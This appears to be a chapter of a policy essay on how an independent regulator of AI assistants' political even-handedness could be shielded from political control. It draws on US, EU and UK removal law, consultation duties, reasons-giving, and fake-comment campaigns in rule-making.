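*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes an outside body to judge what AI organisations report about who controls their systems. It tests that body's own independence by asking who can remove a member and who pays them. These are good first questions, but a regulator could pass both tests and still have to obey directions or submit its drafts to a minister.

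### Removal in the United States

In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, because the two men disagreed about policy. The FTC's statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

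The Supreme Court sided with the estate in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Nine years earlier, it had struck down limits on removing a postmaster, whose work was purely executive. It now reasoned that the Federal Trade Commission was different because its work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", so Congress could limit the president's power to remove commissioners. Many later commissions relied on this ruling.

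The distinction was never very secure, because a commission that writes rules and sues companies for breaking them looks much like part of the executive. From 2010 the Court narrowed the precedent. *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) concerned an agency with a single director whom the president could remove only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Five of the nine justices held that this violated the separation of powers, but they left the protection of multi-member commissions in place. A year later, in *Collins v. Yellen*, the Court applied the same reasoning to the agency that oversees the large mortgage companies, and President Biden replaced its director the same day.

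In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing either of wrongdoing. A district court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement in July, but in September the Supreme Court let her dismissal take effect while it considered the case. On 29 June 2026 it ruled 6–3 for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts's majority held that the president may remove any subordinate who exercises the president's power, and that Congress may not require cause. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* entirely. At the hearing Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, one of the three dissenters, had warned that a president could replace scientists, doctors and economists with loyalists who know nothing about the work.

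The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. In August 2025 Trump had announced that he was dismissing Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. Cook replied that he had no legal cause to do so. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on the same day as *Slaughter*, five justices cited the Federal Reserve's history of independence from presidential control and a statute that gives governors a set term and allows removal only for cause. They held that a governor must receive notice and some opportunity to respond before dismissal, and that Cook could stay in office while her case continued. In early August 2026 the White House notified her that Trump was considering dismissing her and gave her three weeks to reply.

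For-cause protection of this kind guarantees a procedure, but how much it protects an official depends on what counts as cause. The district judge in Cook's case thought conduct before a governor took office could not be cause on its own. If it could, a president who wanted to remove a governor might search her whole past for grounds.

A norms body would struggle to qualify for the Federal Reserve's exception. The Federal Reserve supervises banks as well as setting interest rates, and supervision is much like other regulators' work, so the exception seems to rest on the institution's particular history, which a new regulator of AI behaviour would not share.

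### White House review of draft rules

Trump had already moved to control independent agencies by other means. Executive Order 14215, which he signed on 18 February 2025, requires them to send significant draft regulations to the White House before publication, for review by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. This office was created in 1980 and is part of the Office of Management and Budget. It reviews the drafts of ordinary departments under an order that President Clinton signed in 1993, which had exempted independent commissions from this review. Under Clinton's order, a department must analyse the costs and benefits of any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, and the office normally has up to 90 days to examine a draft.

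Review of this kind provides some accountability, because the agency must justify its draft to people who can question it. But nobody has a good way to put a dollar value on a fair answer about the voting age, so a reviewer who disliked the even-handedness rule could keep asking for better numbers. The reviewer would also work for Vought, whose guidance on neutral language models already sets out the administration's view of the subject.

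The order requires each independent agency to submit drafts for review, appoint a White House liaison and consult the White House regularly. The budget office oversees the agencies' spending, and officials across the executive branch must follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's decisions on interest rates but covers its supervision of banks.

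The requirement about legal interpretation is the most worrying one for a body that has to be fair between parties. The Democratic Party sued over it within two weeks, arguing that the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, could not lawfully take its reading of that law from the president. In June 2025 a judge dismissed the suit because the party lacked standing (a sufficient stake to sue), without deciding whether the requirement was lawful. The order has become harder to resist since *Slaughter*, because the president can now fire a commissioner who ignores it. A later president could revoke the order in a day, but Congress cannot restore the commissioners' protection from removal by ordinary statute.

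### "Complete independence" in the European Union

European law has moved the other way for regulators that protect personal data. A 1995 directive required the national authorities to act "with complete independence", and the European Court of Justice explained what this forbids in *Commission v Germany* (2010). Germany's state governments scrutinised the authorities that supervised data processing by private companies. Germany argued that the authorities only had to be independent of the companies, and that the scrutiny was just the administration checking itself.

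The European Court of Justice disagreed. It read "complete" as ruling out any direct or indirect outside influence on the authority's decisions, including the government's. It accepted that Germany wanted only to keep the authorities within the law. But scrutiny let a state government influence decisions, or even cancel and replace them. That government might have its own interests in a case: it might be a partner of the company under investigation, want access to the company's databases for tax or police work, or want to protect an important local employer.

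Even without any abuse of power by Germany, the mere risk of political influence was enough, for two reasons. First, an authority that knows what its overseers prefer may adjust its decisions in advance ("prior compliance" in the judgment). Second, an authority that guards a fundamental right must be above any suspicion of partiality. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to a body that decides how AI assistants describe a government.

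Germany also argued that democracy requires officials who interfere with citizens' rights to answer to a minister, because the minister answers to parliament. The Court replied that democracy permits public bodies outside the ministerial hierarchy as long as they obey the law and courts can review what they do. It called the absence of any parliamentary influence "inconceivable", but said that parliament or the government may, for example, appoint an authority's leaders, and that the legislature may define the authority's powers and require it to report to parliament.

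The European Court of Justice's *Commission v Hungary* (2014) concerned the removal of András Jóri, who became Hungary's data protection supervisor in September 2008 for a six-year term. At the end of 2011 Hungary abolished his office as part of a constitutional reform and created a new authority with essentially the same tasks. The president appointed someone else to head it, on the prime minister's proposal.

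Hungary argued that a state may reorganise its own institutions, and that independence protects how an authority works, not a particular person's job. The Court agreed that Hungary could choose a new model but held that it had to let Jóri serve out his term. If governments could end terms early, the threat of removal would encourage every supervisor to comply with the government's wishes in advance, and calling the removal a reorganisation did not change that. Hungary could not rely on the reform's constitutional status either, because a member state cannot use its own constitution to excuse a breach of EU law.

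The judgment in Jóri's favour came more than two years after he had left office and less than six months before his term would have ended. The court found that Hungary had broken the law but did not order the government to reinstate him. A government willing to lose in court can therefore still get most of what it wants from an unlawful dismissal, unless a court can suspend the dismissal during the case.

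Hungary also argued that a supervisor who hopes for a second term, or for another public post, too has a reason to please politicians. It meant this to show that the Commission's position was too broad. The argument works better as a reason to give members of a norms body a single long term with no reappointment.

In 2021 the Court ruled that EU law requires the national energy regulator to be independent of the legislature as well as the government, according to White & Case's *European Court of Justice on Independence of German Energy Regulator*, a law firm's summary of the judgment. Parliament's power to define a regulator's tasks is therefore limited where EU law has already assigned those tasks.

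### Ministers and Ofcom

British law gives ministers more say over Ofcom's online safety work than the EU judgments would allow over a data protection authority, but it requires them to act mostly in public. Ofcom's codes describe measures that online services can take to meet their legal duties. Companies may choose other measures, but those that follow a code count as complying, so whoever controls a code has a lot of influence over what companies do.

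The Online Safety Bill as first drafted would have let a minister direct changes to some draft codes "for reasons of public policy", which could cover almost anything. Carnegie UK (2023), a charitable foundation, called this a significant interference in Ofcom's independence and noted that Ofcom thought the power might weaken the regime. Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2023), in *Secretary of State powers in the Online Safety Bill*, objected to giving a minister of any party a say in decisions about regulating speech.

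Parliament narrowed the minister's power to direct changes to Ofcom's codes before it passed the Act. Under Part 3, which covers regulated user-to-user and search services, Ofcom must send each draft code to the minister. She must lay it before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable unless she intends to direct changes. If neither House rejects the draft within 40 days, not counting long breaks, Ofcom issues the code and it takes effect 21 days later. The minister may direct changes to meet an international obligation, or for "exceptional reasons" of national security, public safety, public health or relations with a foreign government. The grounds are somewhat wider for codes on terrorism and child sexual abuse.

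A direction may not require Ofcom to include a particular measure in a code. The minister must normally publish the direction with her reasons, but she may withhold them if publication would harm national security, public safety or foreign relations. She must still publicly disclose that the direction exists. Ofcom must comply, and the minister may issue further directions on the same grounds until she is satisfied. After most directions, both Houses must vote to approve the revised code, so intervening makes it harder for the code to pass without debate.

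Ministers can also set priorities. Part 9 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets the minister publish a statement of the government's strategic priorities after giving Ofcom at least 40 days to comment and Parliament another 40 days to object. The minister may not amend the statement for five years unless there is a general election or a significant change in government policy, so the limit does little to constrain a government that changes its policy.

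The *Statement of Strategic Priorities for Online Safety* (2025) from DSIT, Britain's technology ministry, was the first of its kind and took effect on 2 July 2025. It listed five priorities, including regulation quick enough to deal with new harms such as AI-generated content. Ofcom must "have regard" to the statement, explain within 40 days what it will do about it, and publish a review every year, but it does not have to obey it. The Online Safety Act Network, a campaign group, saw no apparent link between the priorities and Ofcom's plan of work. If that is right, the duty to have regard may not change much. But DSIT also raised the possibility of new legislation if Ofcom lacked the powers to help achieve the priorities, and a regulator may take that more seriously than the duty itself.

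The minister's quickest power is for emergencies. If she reasonably believes there is a threat to public health, public safety or national security, she can make Ofcom require online services to publish what they are doing about it. Part 9 does not require her to consult anyone or wait for Parliament first. She cannot use the power to make a company remove or rewrite anything.

### Should elected leaders have these powers?

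The case for control by a president or minister is that a regulator that can fine a company, or decide what millions of people read in an AI assistant's answers, exercises public power and should answer to someone voters can remove. Voters cannot remove a commissioner, who can stay in office until her term ends whatever they think. A government that wins an election on a promise to change AI rules may also spend most of its term facing a board that its defeated opponents chose.

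This argument is stronger for a norms body than for a central bank. Economists know a good deal about how interest rates affect inflation, but no comparable expertise settles whether an assistant should treat abortion as an open moral question. If the choice is about values, it is hard to see why appointed specialists should have the final word. Independence from ministers also doesn't guarantee independence from AI companies, which may be the regulator's main source of information and its staff's next employers.

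*The Independence Illusion*, from the Society for Computers and Law, applies a similar argument to *Commission v Germany*. Even with judges, who need independence more than anyone, someone will step in if they sleep through closing arguments, and that person will probably come from the state. The scrutiny in Germany was meant to check whether the authorities' work was rational, lawful and proportionate, and it is fair to ask who should do that if ministers may not.

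The case against letting a president dismiss regulators also starts from accountability to voters. An election can hold a president to account only if voters can find out what he has done, and a growing number of them use AI assistants to do so. If he can dismiss the regulators who decide whether the assistants' answers are fair, he gains influence over the evidence voters use to judge him. A later election cannot be relied on to correct this, because the distortion affects that election too.

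Presidential control can also weaken the elected legislature. When Congress passes a law requiring even-handed assistants and creates a body to enforce it, a president who dislikes the law would normally need Congress to repeal it. If he can dismiss everyone who enforces it, he can get much of the same result alone. The power works even when he doesn't use it, because a chair who expects to lose her job over a ruling may never make it. In that case there is no order for a committee, court or journalist to object to.

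The objections seem to me stronger for the even-handedness rule, because no appeal to voters can justify a power over what voters learn about the person who uses it.

The democratic argument still gives considerable support to ordinary political control of the regulator's budget and remit, but it does not justify dismissal at will or private instructions about what counts as "contested".

### What a new government could do to the even-handedness rule

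Suppose a party wins office after promising to lower the voting age, and wants AI assistants to present the change as clearly right. It could try to repeal the even-handedness rule. It could also keep the rule and have the norms body stop classing the voting age as "contested", which fewer people would notice.

In the United States, the president could dismiss the body's members on his first day, including any in seats the statute reserved for the other party. The rule would stay in force, since repealing it normally requires public notice and comment. But the new members could immediately drop open investigations and publish guidance with a shorter list of contested questions. Under Executive Order 14215, the attorney general could also issue the official interpretation of the statute. If the president dismissed members and appointed nobody, the body might lack a quorum to act, leaving the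 rule unenforced. Congress could limit the damage by defining "contested" in the statute, but the definition would then be slow to update.

A government in the EU would have much less control over the norms body if the body had the same protection as a data protection authority. The government could not instruct the body, review its decisions or replace its chair early, even by abolishing the body and creating another. It would have to wait until the chair's term ended to appoint someone more sympathetic. However, the two judgments interpret a directive on personal data and do not automatically cover a regulator of AI behaviour. If the regulator's complete independence rested only on a national statute, a later parliament could usually remove it.

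Under rules like those for Ofcom, a British minister could not order a change to the even-handedness rule just because her party disliked it. Her powers of direction mostly apply to drafts, so a rule already in force would be safe until the regulator proposed to amend it. If the US government then complained that the revised rule burdened American developers, the minister might direct the regulator to weaken it on foreign relations grounds. The ban on requiring a particular measure would not clearly prevent this, because it covers adding measures to a code and does not mention removing them.

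She could also issue new priorities soon after the election, but the two 40-day periods mean this would take nearly three months at best. The body would then only have to consider the priorities. A government with a secure Commons majority could instead pass an Act repealing the rule, but that would probably take longer, and ministers would have to defend it in Parliament.

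## Duties to consult and give reasons

Limits on a minister's power to dismiss or direct the regulator stop the minister from dictating a rule, but they do not make the regulator explain it. Legislatures therefore usually require the regulator to publish a draft, hear objections and give reasons for its decision. Anyone may take part, including people no committee would call as witnesses, and committees, courts and auditors can check the resulting documents.

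### From draft to final rule

The United States has an especially detailed version of this procedure. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how federal agencies make rules, and courts have added much to its short text. If the norms body were an American agency, it would first have to publish the proposed even-handedness rule, cite its legal authority to make it, and disclose the main data behind it. A federal appeals court established the disclosure requirement in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), after the Environmental Protection Agency had set limits for cement plants without letting the companies see the details of its tests in time to respond.

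The public then comments in writing, often for 30 to 60 days. The agency must answer significant objections, roughly those that would call for a change to the rule if they were right. It would have to answer a developer's complaint that nobody can tell a "main" position from a marginal one, but not a letter that only calls the rule a disgrace. The agency may revise its draft in response, but the final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. If the norms body proposed a rule for chatbots and then extended it to talking toys, toymakers could object that they had no warning.

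The agency publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The Act requires only a "concise general statement", but agencies that expect a lawsuit write far more. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a recent revision of the American limit on fine particles in the air. The agency took three years to change one number, and in doing so processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble.

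Costly rules also need an impact assessment, which compares the likely effects of the proposal with those of the alternatives. For the even-handedness rule, staff could estimate what developers would spend on testing. They should also describe the effects that can't be measured in money, including unwelcome ones, such as assistants that refuse more political questions or give longer and duller answers.

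The Act exempts policy statements and rules that only interpret existing law from notice and comment. A new majority on the norms body could therefore shorten the list of "contested" questions without consulting anyone, because the list could look like mere interpretation. The statute creating the body should require the same procedure for the list as for the rule itself, with a faster version for new controversies.

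### European and British duties

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU legal acts to state their reasons. The Court of Justice has interpreted this to mean that the reasoning must be clear enough for the people affected to understand and for a court to review. For general measures, the Court accepts an outline of the situation and the aims, which EU institutions put in numbered recitals at the start of the text. Article 296 does not require EU institutions to answer each significant objection, which American agencies must do.

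Much of the detail on consultation and impact assessment comes from the European Commission's Better Regulation rules, and the Commission can exempt its proposals from them. In 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had exempted several urgent proposals. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Ombudswoman identifies procedural shortcomings*, the remedies included recording who asked for an exemption, who granted it and on what grounds, and explaining the exemption when the proposal was published. A regulator that sets norms for AI will also face emergencies, and the same record would let a committee check later whether the emergency was real.

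English common law imposes no general duty to consult or to give reasons, although many statutes impose one or both. A public body that does consult must meet the tests from *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*, a 1985 case about school closures. It must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for them to let people respond intelligently, allow adequate time, and take the responses conscientiously into account.

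The UK Supreme Court approved these tests in *R (Moseley) v Haringey* (2014). A London council had lost central funding for a discount on poorer residents' local tax and asked residents about a plan to pass the cut on to them. Its leaflet implied that there was no other way to cover the shortfall, but the council could have raised the tax, cut services or spent reserves, and had already rejected those options. The Court held the consultation unlawful because residents could not respond sensibly without knowing about these alternatives.

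American law does more to make regulators answer objections, while British law does more to make them consult before they have made up their minds. A statute for a regulator that sets AI norms could require both. The regulator would first publish several options without stating a preference. Later it would publish a full draft and have to answer objections to it.

### Reasons given at the time

A duty to give reasons achieves little if the regulator's lawyers can supply better ones later. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that an agency's order must be judged on the grounds the agency gave at the time. Managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred shares while the company was reorganising, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them convert those shares on the same terms as other holders. The SEC relied on what it took to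 be settled judge-made law about people in positions of trust, but the Court found that the earlier cases did not establish such a rule. The SEC's lawyers also defended the order by citing the agency's experience with reorganisations. The Court refused to consider this argument because the SEC had not relied on that experience when it made its decision.

The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result, this time explaining it from its own experience. The Court upheld the second order in 1947. Reconsideration made the commissioners themselves adopt reasoning that only their lawyers had argued before.

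Suppose the norms body classes the voting age as contested because "the public is evenly divided", and a developer shows that polls run two to one against lowering it. The body's lawyers could not then defend the classification in court by arguing that a minority of that size deserves a hearing. The body's members would have to reconsider the question and decide whether they believe that argument, and their decision would also affect how they treat other minority views.

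A regulator can try to protect a decision from judicial review by giving vague reasons, or by giving so many that one is bound to survive. It would do better to state which of its grounds would be enough to justify the decision alone. Courts vary in how closely they examine reasons, but any court will struggle to assess a ground that the regulator never committed itself to.

### Procedure as political control

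Consultation also serves the politicians who created the regulator. *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), by Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, begins with the problem that an agency knows more about its work than legislators do. Legislators can monitor and punish the agency, but both take effort, and punishment may come too late to undo a policy that has already gained defenders. An agency that must announce its plans and wait for comments before acting cannot easily surprise the legislature, and affected groups have time to complain to their representatives. This extends the "fire alarm" idea that McCubbins had developed with Schwartz.

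Procedure can also favour some groups over others, which the three political scientists called stacking the deck. One of their examples is the burden of proof. An American drug company must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. But under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, regulators had to show that a chemical was dangerous before restricting it, and they restricted very few.

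A legislature could bias the norms body's decisions with a single statutory clause on the burden of proof. If the statute presumes that a political question is contested unless the body proves otherwise, assistants will include fringe positions more often. If the body must instead prove that a question is contested, assistants will more often present the prevailing opinion as settled. Legislators could therefore influence how assistants discuss immigration even if they are barred from instructing the body on it. However, the statute would be public, so their rivals could read it and try to amend it.

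The theory probably assumes too much foresight on the part of legislators, since judges, not the coalition that passed the 1946 Act, developed the duties to disclose data and answer objections. Procedure can also favour those who can afford to use it. Caputo argued that a construction company ready to sue over a pollution rule has a place in the bargaining, while children with asthma do not. With the norms body, a large AI developer would have that place, and users who never learn that an answer was slanted would not.

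### When having to justify a decision improves it

Having to give reasons might also improve the decision itself, because people who expect to explain a choice may think harder about it. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the experiments on this and found that the benefit depends on fairly narrow conditions. People thought more self-critically when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to justify it, and when they did not know what their audience believed. It also helped if the audience was well informed, cared about accuracy, had a legitimate reason to ask, and was interested in how people reached the decision rather than in a particular outcome.

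People who knew the audience's views tended to move toward them, while those who had already committed themselves tended to look for arguments in their own defence. Accountability did not help people who lacked the knowledge to do better, and it sometimes led people to give weight to irrelevant information because they were trying to use everything. Tetlock later told Julie Beck of *The Atlantic* that accountability virtually always influences decisions but "it's not always good".

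Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, often with students. *Do the Right Thing* instead tested staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability did not always lead them to stress the most accurate information, and it could lead them to stress what the people they answered to would find acceptable. A regulator whose budget and reappointment depend on known politicians is in much the same position.

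The experiments support the British insistence on consulting at a formative stage. By the time an American agency publishes a full draft, its staff may have worked on it for years and its head may have praised it in speeches, both of which encourage defensive reasoning. Caputo described agencies that reply to comments in a way meant to avoid losing in court rather than to be clear. The norms body could discourage defensive reasoning by telling staff at the start that a review panel will question them, but choosing the panel's members by lot from a politically mixed pool only after the draft is finished. Staff then could not tailor the draft to the members' known opinions.

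### Does procedure slow regulators down?

Many American lawyers believe these duties have made rule-making so slow that agencies avoid it, a problem they call ossification. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the claim in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), using regulations that the US Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990. If the thesis were right, the department should have produced fewer rules, and taken longer over them, as courts and presidents added requirements. Yackee and Yackee found little sign of a serious slowdown. The department kept issuing many rules and finished most of them reasonably quickly after proposing them.

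This is good evidence that procedure does not generally paralyse agencies, but it covers only one department, and the data end in 1990. A count of published rules also leaves out rules that an agency never attempted, and timing a rule from its proposal leaves out the work done beforehand. For example, the environmental agency announced its review of the fine-particle limit in June 2021, proposed the new limit in January 2023 and published the final rule in March 2024. More than half of Caputo's three years had passed before the formal consultation opened.

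Even rulemaking at an ordinary pace may be too slow for AI, because if a rule takes a year to complete, developers may have already replaced the models that prompted it. The norms body should write the even-handedness rule in terms that do not depend on a particular product, and keep fast-changing details in a schedule it can amend after a short consultation.

### Who comments, and who only appears to

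Anyone may comment on a proposed American rule, but few people write the kind of comments that agencies use. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They excluded 10,452 because comments that short were unlikely to contain much substance. Individuals had written about four-fifths of those. In the 2,664 comments that remained after further checks, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups when the researchers controlled for length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law.

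Tran and colleagues saw little support here for the fear that industry captures regulators merely by flooding them with technical information in comments. But they counted citations, which are a poor measure of influence. A developer can make a persuasive claim about its own model without citing anything, and people outside the company may be unable to check it. The earlier research they reviewed is mixed. Some of it found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. A study of 854 federal rules found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment. That is not necessarily a failure, since an agency that answers an objection and rejects it has still explained its decision.

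Former officials of the environmental agency said in another survey that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. That preference makes sense for a pollution limit, but for the even-handedness rule it would put many people at a disadvantage. Someone who argues that an assistant should not treat her faith as one option among several is making a relevant point, but she has no data to attach.

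The Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider the number of comments they receive, although large numbers attract attention, as Marcum and Paine (2026) pointed out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*. Proposals rarely draw more than 100,000 comments. The official count has also been unreliable, because until September 2026 the form on regulations.gov, the federal comment site, let people state how many others an attached file represented. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) described a test in which they raised one count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a plan to change federal research grants, when the true figure was about 164,000.

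The largest known comment fraud occurred in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was planning to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The commission received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General concluded in 2021 that about 18 million were fake (The Daily Beast, *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*). About 7.7 million came from one college student, who supported the rules. One comment in favour of repeal carried the name of a man who had died seven years earlier, according to the Attorney General's report, excerpted in beSpacific's *Fake Comments* (2021).

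The broadband industry paid for a campaign that produced another 8.5 million comments. It hired consultants, who hired firms to find people willing to sign. BuzzFeed News, in *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*, reported that one advertising company claimed to have recruited more than 1.5 million people but had recruited none. It had copied about 1.4 million names from a stolen database, and most of the rest from an earlier campaign. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. Three firms responsible for 5.4 million comments agreed to pay over $4.4 million. The FCC repealed the rules, and nobody can show that the fake comments changed the outcome.

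Earlier fake comments were often easy to spot because they repeated the same sentences, but AI can write a different letter for each name. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted 7 to 5 to reject a plan to charge fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 opposing messages through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy. Agency staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, and three of the five who replied knew nothing about the messages (Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*). Five replies are far too few to estimate the extent of the fraud, and it is unclear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick denies sending anything without consent. The board also had other reasons for caution, including a federal prosecutor's threat to sue over any ban or penalty on gas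 appliances. But insiders thought the messages almost certainly had an effect, and even a small one could have changed the result of such a close vote.

California responded with a law that the governor approved on 30 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces the text. Under the law, AI systems are not "persons" entitled to comment, and nobody may knowingly use AI to pretend that a human being contacted an agency. People may still use AI to help with their own comments, provided they send roughly as many as an ordinary person would. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of the bill, records the opponents' view that it put up barriers to participation without really dealing with fraud. They have a point, because most comments are text, and the committee described the detection tools that the law lets agencies use as tools for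 audio, images and video. An earlier California law requires AI companies to provide those tools. The ban on using AI also would not have covered the 2017 fraudsters, who needed only a stolen list of names.

The norms body would be wiser to check commenters' identities than to guess who wrote their comments. In every consultation, it could write to a random sample of commenters and publish how many confirmed their comments. It could also group comments by argument and answer each argument once. If it wants to know how many people hold a view, it would learn much more from a properly sampled survey than from any number of comments.

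Regulators can use the same technology. The benchmark *DOCKET* (2026) covers 558 sets of American rule-making documents and tests, among other tasks, how well language models predict what the public will say about a proposed rule. The norms body could use a model that does this well to anticipate objections from people who never write in, although predicting their objections would not give them a say in the decision. Caputo favours using AI to process comments if agencies document each system's purpose, testing and versions. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, replied that agencies may just produce better-looking justifications if their incentives don't change. Former officials also warn that courts could overturn rules made with AI's help (SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026)).

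*Chenery* suggests that a model may sort the comments but should not compose the reasons after the members have voted, because the published grounds would then not be the ones on which they acted. An additional problem is that the norms body may be using a developer's model to summarise complaints about that developer. It should at least have people read a random sample of the original complaints.

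### Reasons for a value choice

A regulator that limits a pollutant can point to deaths avoided, but the norms body has no comparable evidence that assistants should keep their political opinions to themselves, and it will be tempted to present this judgement as a finding. Wendy Wagner's *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995) argues that agencies disguise policy choices as science, partly because courts and the public accept them more readily in that form. People who disagree with the choice then have to attack the science, and the agency does not answer their real objection.

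In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that new power relations, including those that rest on opaque computer systems, are generally permissible only if power is exercised legitimately and by those with proper authority. Reasonably competent members of the community must also be able to determine that this is so. By this standard, a regulator owes its explanation to the whole community, not just to the company that must comply. A 200-page preamble written for judges would satisfy an appeals court but fail this standard, because hardly any citizen could use it.

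Data cannot refute a value premise, but people can still ask whether it comes from the statute or from the members' own convictions, and whether the body also applies it when the result favours the other political side. A body that calls gun control contested because the public is divided must also call abortion contested if the public is equally divided on it. Political philosophers who follow John Rawls add that officials should justify their use of power with reasons that citizens of different faiths and parties could accept. "Citizens should make up their own minds" might qualify, but "the conservatives are right about immigration" would not.

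Critics of Rawls reply that such reasons are less neutral than they look. People who believe that abortion is killing do not consider a balanced summary fair, and neither do people who see a ban as an attack on women's basic rights. This objection seems correct, and no wording of the rule will remove it. The regulator can acknowledge that it has taken a position on how companies should treat moral disagreement, and give its reasons.

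### A model statement for the even-handedness rule

The statement below shows how the norms body might do this in one page. The evidence, the Act and the dissent in it are invented.

> We rely on two factual claims, that many people ask AI assistants about politics and that the answers can change what they think. Surveys support the first claim well. We are less sure of the second, because most of the experiments we found measured opinions soon after one conversation. In our own tests, four of nine assistants volunteered a view on whether the voting age should be sixteen. We have published every question and answer. We also rely on two value premises, which no evidence could prove. The first, from section 2 of our Act, is that people should be able to form political opinions without being steered by a company they did not choose for its politics. The second is that an assistant should not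 treat a disagreement as settled when it is mainly about values and a substantial part of the public is on each side. This second premise is our own judgement, and Parliament may replace it. We rejected three alternatives. Labelling each assistant's political leaning would not show users what an answer left out. Having assistants refuse political questions would be easy to enforce but would hurt people who have little time to read. A rule for election campaigns only would cost less but would ignore the years in which most opinions form. Groups on both sides of the abortion debate objected that presenting it as open is itself a moral position. We agree, but we kept the rule because every other default we considered would have a company choose a side for its users. Small parties feared that "main positions" would exclude them. We did not extend the term to every party, but assistants must now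 describe any party's position fairly when a user asks. One of our five members dissents. She would cover only questions now before Parliament, because she thinks we cannot define "contested" more broadly without favouring someone.

Dividing the statement this way lets different critics challenge specific parts of it. A researcher can rerun the voting-age test, and a legislator who rejects the second value premise can propose an amendment. If new experiments showed that assistants' effects on opinion fade within a day, the first premise would be much weaker, and the body would have to decide whether the second justifies the rule alone. Later members can see from the dissent that a narrower rule had support and why it was rejected.

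Facts and values are not completely separate. "A substantial part of the public" needs a threshold, and choosing 10% over 30% is a value judgement. The test behind "four of nine" also involves a value judgement, since someone had to decide which phrases count as volunteering a view.

### Standards the public cannot read

Regulators often leave such details to technical standards, many of which private organisations write. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission asks two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to draft these standards. National standards organisations have traditionally sold copies, so people might have to pay to read a text that largely determines what a law means in practice.

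Two non-profits, California's Public.Resource.Org and Ireland's Right to Know, challenged this practice. They asked the Commission for four standards relevant to toy safety, and it refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. They lost in the EU's General Court, but on 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for them in case C-588/21 P. It held that the standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest therefore required their disclosure (IPPT's *Toy safety standards part of EU law* (2024)). Danish Standards' *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) stressed that the judgment leaves copyright in place. People entitled to read a standard may therefore still not be free to republish it.

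People can read a finished standard and still not know why the drafters chose it. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the Commission had not done enough to make the drafting of AI standards transparent, inclusive and accountable. The European Commission (2025) had earlier said that it was not responsible for what the two standards bodies produce or how they produce it, and that it could only review finished drafts and decide whether to endorse them.

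On 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman decided the case and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She still urged it to press those bodies for more transparent procedures. Her finding is reassuring about the Commission's supervision, but that supervision does not let outsiders learn which alternatives a drafting committee rejected or who argued against them.

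A norms body that used an outside standard to test AI systems for even-handedness would delegate part of its value judgement to the standard's drafters. The statute should make any such standard free to read and require the drafters to publish the options they rejected and any dissents. It should also require the body to adopt the drafters' reasons before the standard takes effect. For example, if the standard counted a refusal to discuss the voting age as a fair answer, the body's chair would have to defend that choice.

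## Judicial review and appeals

Published reasons matter more when someone can challenge them in court. In judicial review, a court can set aside an unlawful decision, but it does not normally decide which policy would have been best. A regulator can carry on as before after a hostile committee hearing, whereas a court order binds it. However, courts review only the decisions that someone challenges, and lawsuits are expensive.

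### From claim to remedy

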